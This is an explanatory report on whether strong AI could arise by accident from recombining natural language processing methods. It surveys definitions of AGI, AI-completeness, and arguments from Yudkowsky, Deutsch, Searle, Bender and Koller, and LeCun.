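# Could a strong AI arise accidentally from recombining natural language processing algorithms?

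## What the question means

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to analyse, translate and produce human language, and to answer questions in it. Engineers often build new language systems by joining or rearranging older ones. In this report, strong AI means a machine with general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and do most of the mental tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. The question is whether people who were only recombining language methods could build such a machine by accident.

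People were asking a similar question well before chatbots became common. The blog post *Will Strong AI Occur By Accident?* (Singularity & The Price of Rice, 2007) started from a magazine article on how to build intelligent machines. According to the article, natural intelligence probably consists of hundreds or thousands of specialised subsystems, so an artificial version would need many authors and many laboratories. The article was about deliberate collaboration, but the blogger wondered what would happen if "all the necessary ingredients get together accidentally", perhaps on the internet.

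The question is hard to answer with a plain yes or no because "strong AI", "recombining" and "by accident" each have several meanings. It could be about a conscious mind arising when engineers connect a translator to a search engine, or about unplanned abilities, such as a program for continuing text also being able to do algebra.

### Strong AI, general intelligence and consciousness

The older sense of "strong AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. "Weak AI" was the modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Programmers use "strong AI" differently. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, describes the "strong AI problem" as "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence", without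 mentioning minds. This question concerns the programmers' sense.

Researchers now mostly say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing as "strong AI". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book that Ben Goertzel co-edited.

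Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on how general and how good a machine has to be. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine definitions and proposes a scale with two dimensions, breadth and performance. A "competent" AGI on this scale does most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts the tests psychologists use on people. It gives equal weight to ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Those models are old now, but a machine with similarly uneven abilities could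 be far better than most people at some things and still miss the definition because of one gap.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human ability as the standard, because human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way" and matching it therefore proves nothing about generality. That may well be right about the word "general", but it matters less here, since the interesting possibility is a machine that can do what people do, whether or not that counts as general.

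The answer depends partly on the threshold for strong AI, though. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a program that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right, strong AI has existed for years, and the only remaining question is whether it arose by accident.

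Whether a strong AI would be conscious, meaning whether it would experience anything, is a separate question. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because they define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Research on brains gives some support for this separation. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, points out that a complex system's ability to learn and respond sensibly does not show that it experiences anything. Some patients who do not respond at all turn out to be conscious. *Probing for consciousness in machines* notes that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, was meant to test only intelligence. So if a strong AI arose by accident, that would not settle whether it was conscious.

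### One sentence, two ways of processing it

Suppose a library's computer receives the question "Which books did Anna return on Monday?"

An older NLP system passes the question through a chain of modules, each a program that does one limited job. A splitter separates the question into seven words and a question mark. A tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, which is harder than it looks because "books" can be a verb (she books a flight) and "return" can be a noun. A parser works out from the grammar that Anna did the returning, the books are what she returned, and "on Monday" gives the time. Another module turns this structure into a database query, roughly "list every title where the borrower is Anna and the return date is last Monday". The final module runs the query and inserts the titles into a ready-made sentence.

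Only part of this chain deals with meaning. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) treats tagging as a supporting operation and reserves "understanding", in the field's technical sense, for steps such as turning a question into a query. The chain is also fragile, because if the tagger wrongly labels "books" as a verb, every later module works from that mistake. It can't summarise a novel unless someone writes more modules.

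A language model does the whole job with one program. The program converts the question into numbers and runs them through a neural network, which is in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network calculates a probability for each possible next piece of the text (a word or part of a word). The program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A good model gives the right titles if the text includes the loan records, but without them it may give plausible titles that Anna never borrowed. Nobody wrote a tagger or a parser for it, and the same network will summarise the novel if the text includes that request.

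Most language models use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. At each layer, a transformer updates the numbers that represent each piece of text by mixing in numbers from other pieces, with weights that depend on the text. The word "books" can therefore affect how the model processes "return".

Training sets the parameters. Engineers run the model over a great deal of text and adjust the parameters to reduce one number, the training loss, which for a language model is its average surprise at the true next piece. For a text of N pieces x₁ to x_N, the loss is

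L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If a model gave the true next piece a probability of one half, the surprise at that point is 1 bit. If it gave one in a thousand, the surprise is about 10 bits. The formula uses only this probability and has no separate terms for grammar, arithmetic or Anna.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters while keeping much the same method. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, so that they become more likely, rather than by having it copy examples.

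It would be odd to exclude language models from NLP. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) describes them as NLP systems at their core, since they take in text and produce text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places language modelling among the tasks of language generation, which is one of NLP's two main branches, along with language understanding.

In the narrow sense, "recombining" means wiring finished programs together, as in the library's chain. It can also mean taking known techniques apart and building a new design from them, which then needs training from scratch. This report uses it in both senses, to mean making a new system mainly by joining or rearranging methods that already exist. "Mainly" is hard to apply if engineers also add ten thousand times more computation, because it is not obvious whether the new system's abilities come from the recombination or the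 computation.

### Why language might be a special case

For most narrow tasks, such as chess, even a perfect program seems able to do only that task. Many AI researchers suspected that language was different. They called it "AI-complete", meaning that fully solving it would amount to solving the problem of building a generally intelligent machine. They borrowed the term from "NP-complete", which describes a family of computer science problems where a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the others.

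Searle describes a story in which a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers use what they know about restaurants, food and anger to infer that he didn't eat it. The AI researcher Roger Schank's programs could handle stories like this because programmers had given them information about restaurants. Stories about other subjects would require different information.

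In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro gave a general argument that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge and people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language. The argument is incomplete, because knowing many facts is not the same as being able to learn a new skill or plan a journey.

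Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, offers a way to close the gap. In that paper a problem C is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. people can solve C (formally, a "human oracle" with the combined abilities of all human minds can solve it);
2. a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time does not explode as the input grows, can convert any other problem that people can solve into C.

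Conversation passes, because anyone can put a problem to a conversation partner as a question and take the reply as the solution. Question answering also passes, since a program that answered every question as a person would could also hold a conversation. Yampolskiy adds the condition that questions must be able to refer back to earlier ones, because the machines of the time were already good enough at stand-alone questions. His example is IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Chess fails, because a board position can carry only a little information.

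If language is AI-complete, an accidental strong AI is easier to imagine. A team trying only to build a perfect translator would, if it succeeded, also have built a strong AI, because perfect translation would require general intelligence.

The same argument implies that day will be harder to reach, because a perfect translator would be exactly as difficult to build as general intelligence. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, had already declared that goal out of reach. According to the 1991 edition of the Jargon File, problems like language "may appear to be modular", but all attempts to solve them had failed because of the context and "intelligence" they seemed to need. A later edition repeats the sentence with the date changed to 2003.

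Machines now translate well, which is some evidence that the hard part is over but does not prove it. AI-completeness is a claim about doing everything a native speaker can do with a language, and a program can translate most sentences correctly without having that full ability. Watson, for example, could answer quiz questions but could not hold a conversation.

### Three senses of accident

An accident can be one of aim, of understanding or of prediction.

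A result is an accident of aim if its builders were trying to make something else. A perfect translator that turned out to be a strong AI would be an accident of this kind.

An unexplained result is one that the builders wanted, though they cannot say why their method produces it. People brewed beer deliberately and reliably for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* describes something similar for strong AI when it suggests that engineers may be unable to build it step by step and may have to let it "come into being on its own".

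An unforeseen result is an ability that appears when or where nobody expected it. In AI the usual term is "emergent ability", meaning one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody specifically trained for. Morris and colleagues use "emergent" more loosely, for any capability the developer did not explicitly anticipate. Poo (2026) seems to refer to the same kind of surprise in *The enchanted loom of artificial general intelligence*, a science journal editorial, which says that language models "surprisingly gained" their command of human language.

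Something can be an accident in one of these senses but not in another, and much disagreement comes from confusing them. Beer was unexplained, but it was both sought and foreseen. One person might say that today's AI was no accident because companies spent billions trying to build it, and another that it was an accident because nobody can explain how it works. They can both be right, because the first is talking about aim and the second about understanding.

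### Four routes and four views

There are four ways in which people might expect such an accident to happen.

- Engineers join modules, each with a limited job, and the whole turns out to be general. This is close to what the 2007 blogger imagined.
- Engineers train a model on text, for the sake of better text, and general ability appears as a side effect.
- A computer searches through combinations of methods and hits on a general design. Mind Matters (2020) quotes a report in *Science* on a small-scale version: the program began with 100 candidate algorithms, which it made by randomly combining mathematical operations, then tested them and improved them over generations.
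- A network of agents becomes general. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a web browser. "Patchwork AGI" is the hypothesis that general intelligence first appears in a network of agents none of which has it alone.

The search route fits the word "accident" least well, because people who set up a search for general intelligence are looking for it, even if they may not foresee or be able to explain the result. With the routes through modules and agents, the difficulty is deciding what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system with its tools and modules included, but they admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the equipment around it.

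Opinion on these routes falls into four main views. One is that people must understand general intelligence before they can build it, so experimenting with language methods will not produce it by accident. Another is that language methods lack something general intelligence needs, however people combine them. The best-known related argument is Searle's, that manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding, though it concerns minds rather than abilities. On the other side, some think general ability is a by-product of learning to predict text, because a model needs much of what thinking involves to predict text very well. Others expect general ability to come from joining many limited programs, and to depend on how the programs are arranged rather than on any one of them.

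## The view that general intelligence must be understood before it can be built

Two of the best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation. Both accept that a machine could have general intelligence, but they doubt that anyone has good reason to expect this to result from accumulating methods without understanding how they would produce it.

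The argument is roughly that nearly all possible machine designs do nothing intelligent, and that saying intelligence "emerges" from complicated systems does not identify the few that would work. Builders therefore need another guide, and only an understanding of how intelligence works is adequate.

### Why a working design is hard to hit

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, describes an enormous space of possible minds in which all of humanity occupies one tiny circle. Two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. Yudkowsky uses this picture to warn against expecting machines to think like people, and the size of the space does not by itself make working designs rare. The argument that they are rare also needs the premise that a mind has many parts that must all fit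 together.

A calculation in the same chapter shows how much that premise matters. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half of the population has each gene, independently of the others. The chance that one animal has all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky uses this figure to explain why complex organs are the same throughout a species, but the arithmetic applies to anything whose parts must all come together by chance at once. With a hundred such parts, the odds fall to about 1 in 10³⁰. Nobody knows how many parts general intelligence needs or how precisely they must fit together, so measurements of how often random programs work are a better guide to the odds.

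Engineers avoid such odds because they understand what they are building. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a theorem from computer science, which says that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it does a given job, even one as simple as multiplication. Chip designers can still make chips that multiply because they only need to find one design they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer chooses a bridge design she can analyse and adds a safety margin, without having to work out how much weight a random heap of steel would hold.

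Builders can also run a system to see whether it works. Someone who knows nothing about circuits can test one on a thousand multiplications and keep it if the answers are right. This is consistent with the theorem, which only means that a thousand correct answers do not guarantee the next one. So builders need understanding to be sure in advance that a system will work, but perhaps not to build one that does.

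### Emergence and the box of spare parts

People who expect intelligence to appear by itself often call it emergent, meaning that the whole has a property that none of its parts has. This sense is broader than the "emergent abilities" of larger language models. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects that the description fits everything bigger than a quark. He accepts "X emerges from Y" when a specific model of Y follows. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics describes how. But someone who learns only that intelligence is emergent can't predict anything about minds that they couldn't predict before. He suggests deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether the sentence loses any information.

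*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the word "emergent" does convey information. Calling consciousness emergent tells you that it arises from interactions among simpler things that lack it, which is more than calling it a phenomenon tells you. That seems right. If intelligence is emergent in this sense, it would be a mistake to search a language system for a single module that contains it. But this doesn't help decide which modules to connect or how, and an accidental builder would have to get that right by luck.

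The Scientific American blog post that suggested letting strong AI emerge on its own admits that this sounds like throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle. A bicycle's ability to carry a rider is also emergent, since no single part has it. The box may contain the parts a bicycle needs, but they still have to be arranged correctly.

The post's author still thought that a strong AI might arise by accident on the internet, because the internet is full of algorithms that look for structure in data, and people's choices continually reshape that data. This is a fair correction to the analogy, since sorting the parts is better than shaking the box. However, a routing algorithm sorts packets to find good routes, and a search company's software looks for patterns to guess what customers will want next. Neither keeps an arrangement because it is more intelligent than the last one. The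 author concluded that nobody knows whether something like a strong AI could emerge this way.

### Alchemists and balloonists

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) collects five plans for getting AI without understanding intelligence:

- run the best available neural networks on a computer that does as many operations per second as a brain;
- wait for the internet to become complex enough;
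- give a program a huge number of common-sense facts and let it reason about them;
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
- repeat evolution on a vast computer.

Yudkowsky thinks much of the appeal of such plans comes from imagining oneself hitting the problem with "a really big rock". He knew someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as anyone spent it. Of the five plans, loading a program with facts is the closest to recombining language methods. Like Shapiro's argument, it leaves a gap between knowing facts and being able to learn.

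He compares the planners to alchemists, who memorised what acids do to various substances but could not explain why any recipe should produce gold. Understanding chemistry made the work much easier and gave scientists a better idea of what was impossible. Similarly, he argues, someone who knows only that birds fly will struggle to build a flying machine, but understanding lift would let them see how something quite unlike a bird could fly.

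Trial and error can produce a working design without a correct theory when that design is close to what people are already trying. In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon carried people into the air, although the brothers thought smoke lifted it. They had seen things rise over fires and could test one bag after another. The alchemists, by contrast, could have tested recipes forever without making gold, because chemical reactions don't turn one element into another. Neither example shows whether a workable design for intelligence is close to what people are already trying.

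The economist Robin Hanson, replying under Yudkowsky's post, doubted that insight would matter most. He wrote that some systems are just a mass of details and that the record of powerful insights in AI did not look encouraging. The day before, he had argued that a good architecture would not be enough without a great deal of content, much of which a machine would have to inherit from human culture. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether people can find them in reasonable time. That is true, but it doesn't rule out Hanson's alternative. If intelligence is mostly detail, builders might achieve it by accumulating the detail, without ever gaining the kind of understanding Yudkowsky wanted.

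### Deutsch's missing idea

Deutsch goes further than Yudkowsky. His 2012 essay for the Oxford Martin School, abridged from his *Aeon* article "Creative Blocks", begins by arguing that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object in as much detail as you like, and a brain is a physical object. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years. He wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

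Deutsch blames a mistake about what thinking is. In his view people, unlike apes and every existing program, can create new explanations by noticing a problem, guessing at an answer and criticising the guess. This account of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and Deutsch says that without it we can't even begin to guess what an AGI program should do. He compares researchers who think of a mind as a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas to doctors who try to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. He concludes that the problem is philosophical and that programmers can't solve it by programming more.

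Deutsch gives another reason in a passage from the full essay quoted in the LessWrong post *Creative blocks*. He says that what distinguishes human brains cannot be specified the way other functions of programs can. A programmer can write down what counts as winning at chess before anyone has written a chess program, but it is much harder to write down what counts as a good explanation of something nobody has yet explained.

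Deutsch nevertheless thinks it plausible that only a single idea is missing, though it will have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasons that humans have general intelligence and apes don't, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

This inference is shaky. A small change in DNA acts on a brain that already exists, and it could have a large effect just by making that brain grow bigger, without containing an idea in any useful sense. If the missing piece really is small, that might help a lucky tinkerer as much as a philosopher, since evolution produced those DNA differences without any theory of intelligence. But a small piece could still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess.

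### The argument from intent

A different argument does not rely on a theory of intelligence. In the LessWrong thread *AI origin question*, someone asked how AGI might plausibly come into existence and listed candidates, including an improved version of Siri, programs that write advertisements or spam people will click on, a stock-market trader, an artificial programmer and a system that searches data for threats to national security. Several of these are language programs. One commenter replied that if people know enough to make such a program generally intelligent "by mistake", they know enough to make an AGI intentionally, so the most plausible origin of AGI is somebody trying to build it.

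The person who started the thread was not convinced. They asked how people would have acquired that knowledge, and whether someone would have used it to make a lot of money before anyone could tell that it was sufficient for AGI. To them, the people then trying to build AGI seemed "like kooks", some of them attached to academic institutions but without much support from respectable people.

This objection is right that there is a gap, because people could know enough to build AGI without realising it. An advertising company might already have every method that AGI requires and combine them for its own purposes before any AGI researcher realised what they could do. Which group succeeded first would then depend on how many teams each had and how likely each team was to find the right combination. If there were a hundred advertising teams for every AGI team, and an AGI team was ten times as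 likely as an advertising team to find the combination in a given year, an advertising team would still be first about ten times out of eleven.

Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that some heads of AI companies are explicitly planning to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and have strong profit incentives to succeed. If some of the best-equipped teams are now looking for general intelligence, a team working on something else, such as advertising, is unlikely to find it first.

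So the argument makes it improbable, at least under present conditions, that anyone will build an AGI without trying to. It doesn't rule out an AGI that its builders can't explain or didn't foresee. A company trying to build one could succeed without understanding why its method worked, just as early brewers made beer without understanding yeast. It could also succeed ten years earlier than planned, or with a model it expected to be a modest improvement.

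Yudkowsky's own later position seems to allow for this. According to *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a critical essay, he apparently doubts that current approaches will scale to AGI but thinks that researchers funded by the money now flowing into the field might "stumble upon" something that works. Those researchers would mostly be looking for AGI or something very like it.

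### Evolution as a counterexample

The obvious objection to all this is that human intelligence exists, and natural selection produced it without understanding anything.

Yudkowsky never denied this. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he says that evolving an AI would eventually work with enough computing power, and so would duplicating a brain. His earlier chapter describes something close to the accident in question, where AI comes about through an "accretion of working algorithms" and the researchers have no deep understanding of how the combined system works. He treats this as one path to catastrophe, because the researchers might wrongly assume that their creation would be friendly. He argued that people who build without understanding have no right to expect success, which is a weaker claim than that they will always fail.

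The usual reply is that evolution had resources no software company has. Yudkowsky guesses that repeating evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon, and that one might have to simulate a quintillion planets, because success on Earth doesn't tell us how many failures to expect elsewhere. Whatever the odds of intelligence evolving on a given planet, people could only find themselves on a planet where it did.

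Evolution also had selection, which the box of spare parts lacks. Take the ten genes again, and suppose each attempt has a one-half chance of supplying any particular gene. If all ten must turn up in the same attempt, the average wait is 1,024 attempts. If the genes arrive one after another and each stays once it has turned up, each takes two attempts on average, so the whole set takes about twenty. But each gene has to be useful when it arrives. As Yudkowsky points out, a gene that depends on another gene brings no significant advantage until the other is reliably present. A blind process can therefore build very complicated machinery, but only if something steadily rewards the intermediate stages.

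This is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to arise just from connecting software together. It is weaker against ordinary engineering, because NLP researchers also keep the combinations that do better on their tests and drop the rest. A defender of the view can say that these researchers are selecting for better translation or search, not general intelligence, but evolution also did not select for most of what people can now do, such as nuclear engineering.

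*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, uses the same fact. It is part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. More or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also produced the brains that invented nuclear reactors, whereas bees, whose brains are specialised for hives, can't build dams. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has some underlying regularity that scientists could one day understand. Their example also makes accidental AI more plausible, because it shows that selection on a limited range of practical problems led to a general ability.

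### Systems that grow

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, poses a bigger problem for this view than evolution does. It needs far less computation than simulating evolution would. Evolution works by trial and error, whereas a training program calculates which direction to change each of a network's billions of parameters to reduce the training loss, then adjusts them all together. Engineers understand this procedure well, but they mostly don't understand how the trained system's parameters produce an answer.

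In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky said two plans would eventually work, but he counted running advanced neural networks on a powerful computer among the doubtful ones. Some readers objected to this attitude well before chatbots became common. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion on LessWrong, a commenter replied, "You can build things you don't understand." The commenter added that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that nobody understood and that outperformed other methods.

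How wrong this makes Yudkowsky depends on what he was claiming. In his 2006 chapter, he likens the early belief that layered networks would be intelligent to alchemy, and in a companion post, *Failure By Analogy*, he attacks the idea that neural networks should work because they resemble the brain. In both, he is criticizing people's reasons, which can be bad even when their prediction is correct. Still, anyone who took the alchemy and flight comparisons seriously in 2008 would have wrongly expected researchers to stay stuck until they had a theory of intelligence.

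Yudkowsky and Soares now say something close to this themselves. They write that attempts to understand intelligence met with years of dead ends, and that AI has progressed in recent years because people found ways to "grow" systems rather than because anyone understood intelligence more deeply. Kraus explains that by "grown, not crafted" they mean that after months of training, nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. The book compares the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

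People who build these systems describe them similarly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares building them to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because developers set the conditions but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved this problem, and that researchers working on it at the leading laboratories flatly disagreed.

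Kraus points out that developers growing an AI can pause the process, check how it is going and change something, whereas no engineer was there to do this during evolution. Such checks may make a result easier to foresee, but they don't explain it.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that people could understand intelligence eventually. They note that scientists know what fire is, even though nobody can predict which ember will float off a burning log first. They also point to Deep Blue, a hand-coded chess program that is superhuman in one domain and fully understood. They now want this understanding mainly for the sake of safety. Yudkowsky was already making that argument in 2008, when he told a neural network enthusiast that even if you could build an AI without knowing how it worked, you couldn't predict that anything good would come of it. Deep learning has not weakened this argument, but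 it has badly weakened the claim that people can't build capable systems without understanding them. Anyone who still defends the original view has to argue that trained systems, however capable, will stop short of general intelligence.

David Deutsch holds roughly this view. A summary of his Cambridge talk, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AI, considered as a program, is the opposite of AGI. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. On this view, a language model can keep improving without getting any closer to general intelligence.

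Deutsch has agreed that a hypothetical case proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. In it, a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. If such a model came from more training of the usual kind, without an advance in philosophy, Deutsch's claim that the philosophy has to come first would be false.

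## The view that language methods lack something essential

While Deutsch criticises gaps in AI researchers' knowledge, other sceptics are more concerned that language systems themselves lack something essential. If these sceptics are right, engineers could never produce strong AI by recombining parsers, translators and transformers, even with a good theory.

These sceptics disagree about what is missing. John Searle, and later the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, say it is meaning. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, says it is a set of abilities, above all predicting what will happen in the physical world. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of AI tests, says it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

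### The Chinese room

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in a rule book, written in English, and it tells him which shapes to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker. Searle's argument is roughly this:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
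2. The man can follow such rules perfectly without understanding a word of Chinese.
3. A computer running the program does only what the man does.
4. So running the program is not enough to understand Chinese.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, recalls making this reply in a 2002 book. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, so nobody should expect the man to either. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes.

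Searle had already considered the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't, but by this point both sides are mostly repeating their starting assumptions.

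Brooks had also argued in 2002 that the Chinese room proved little, because a person would need decades to follow so many rules and our intuitions about something that slow might not apply to a fast computer. ChatGPT has 175 billion learned numbers in place of the rule book and answers at conversational speed. Brooks asked it in Chinese about the artist Ai Weiwei and got a good answer. By his 2002 argument, he should have concluded that it understood Chinese, but he thinks it doesn't because it has no grounding in physical reality. He admits that the two views are inconsistent.

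Who wins this argument matters little to whether strong AI could arise by accident. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If it could also discuss physics, plan a journey and learn a new skill by correspondence, it would have general intelligence as this report uses the term. The Chinese room therefore gives reason to doubt that such a machine would understand anything, but not that engineers might build one by accident.

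The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* uses the story to question what the machine could do, arguing that nobody could write the rule book in advance because new situations draw on an almost endless supply of elements. Suppose a neighbour says, "That tree made it." The listener has to work out that the recent cold weather could have killed the tree. Speakers leave most of this out because they expect listeners to fill it in from experience. To cope, a machine would have to write new rules as it went along. This is an obstacle for hand-written rules, but a trained language model gets its rules from text, which contains a great deal about trees and cold weather.

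### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) deals directly with systems that learn from text. Bender and Koller define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much training data it has.

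In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

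For a while the trick works, because much of the conversation is small talk. Then the islander on the other end describes a catapult she has built from coconuts and rope, and asks how it went when her friend tried it. The octopus can send something like "Great idea!", but it can't build the catapult or work out what might go wrong. Finally she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its replies were useless.

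The usual reply is that text carries a lot of information about the world. Someone who read thousands of remarks about how long it takes to drive between various towns could draw a fairly good map without having visited any of them. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, 2022) argues more generally that much of what a concept means lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn those relations from text.

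Some experimental evidence counts against this view. *From Tokens to States* (2026) discusses OthelloGPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Although the network received only moves, its internal activations encoded the state of the board. The paper infers that critics have confused the text interface of these models with what they represent internally. Othello is an easy case because the moves fully determine the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the world. Still, a system trained only on symbols can evidently learn something about what they describe.

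Current language models also answer the bear question sensibly. A defender of the octopus argument can point out that the models have read a lot about bears, while the octopus had only two people's telegrams. But if more reading fixes the failure, the failure was not evidence of a limit in principle. The philosophical claim that the better answers are still only form remains, but like Searle's argument, it implies no limit on what the models can do.

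The argument also applies less fully to many current models. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than form, such as pictures alongside the words. Many current models learn from images, and from rewards for computer code that runs correctly. Their developers made these additions to improve their products, whether or not they accepted the argument.

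### LeCun's missing abilities

LeCun's case is easier to test because it is about what machines can do. In a July 2025 conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that language models could not yet understand the physical world, remember persistently, reason or plan well enough.

The first of these supports the others. The idea that thinking needs an internal model of the world is old in psychology. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A machine with such a model can simulate several actions and choose the best.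 Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of what they do.

LeCun thinks text contains too little information for such a model. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures for his favourite comparison, between a large model and a four-year-old child. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion pieces of text at 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if vision delivers 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in somewhat over 100 terabytes.

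A byte of vision and a byte of text are hard to compare, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while people wrote the text to tell each other something. Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up with general intelligence, which suggests that the number of terabytes is not what matters. They don't refute LeCun's broader point that intelligence needs contact with some reality richer than text, because they still have touch, hearing and movement.

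In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast how language models learn with how a toddler learns to use a new toy. The toddler may experiment with it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what to do with it, and switches between these without help. An AI model learns "essentially nothing" once it is in use. If its surroundings change, engineers have to collect new data and retrain it, so in effect they do part of its learning for it. Keeping written notes helps a model, but writing notes on how to ride a bicycle is different from learning to ride one.

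The argument about reasoning is that a language model spends the same computation on every word it produces, because it runs through a fixed number of layers each time. If someone asks for only a yes or no, the model can't think longer about a hard question than an easy one. LeCun says people do think longer about hard questions, mostly without writing anything down, and search among possible answers. But a model can produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, and *From Tokens to States* argues that this lets it plan further ahead without any change of design. That seems a good answer to the complaint about fixed computation. LeCun can still say that thinking in words is a clumsy way to imagine physical events, such as how a chair will fall.

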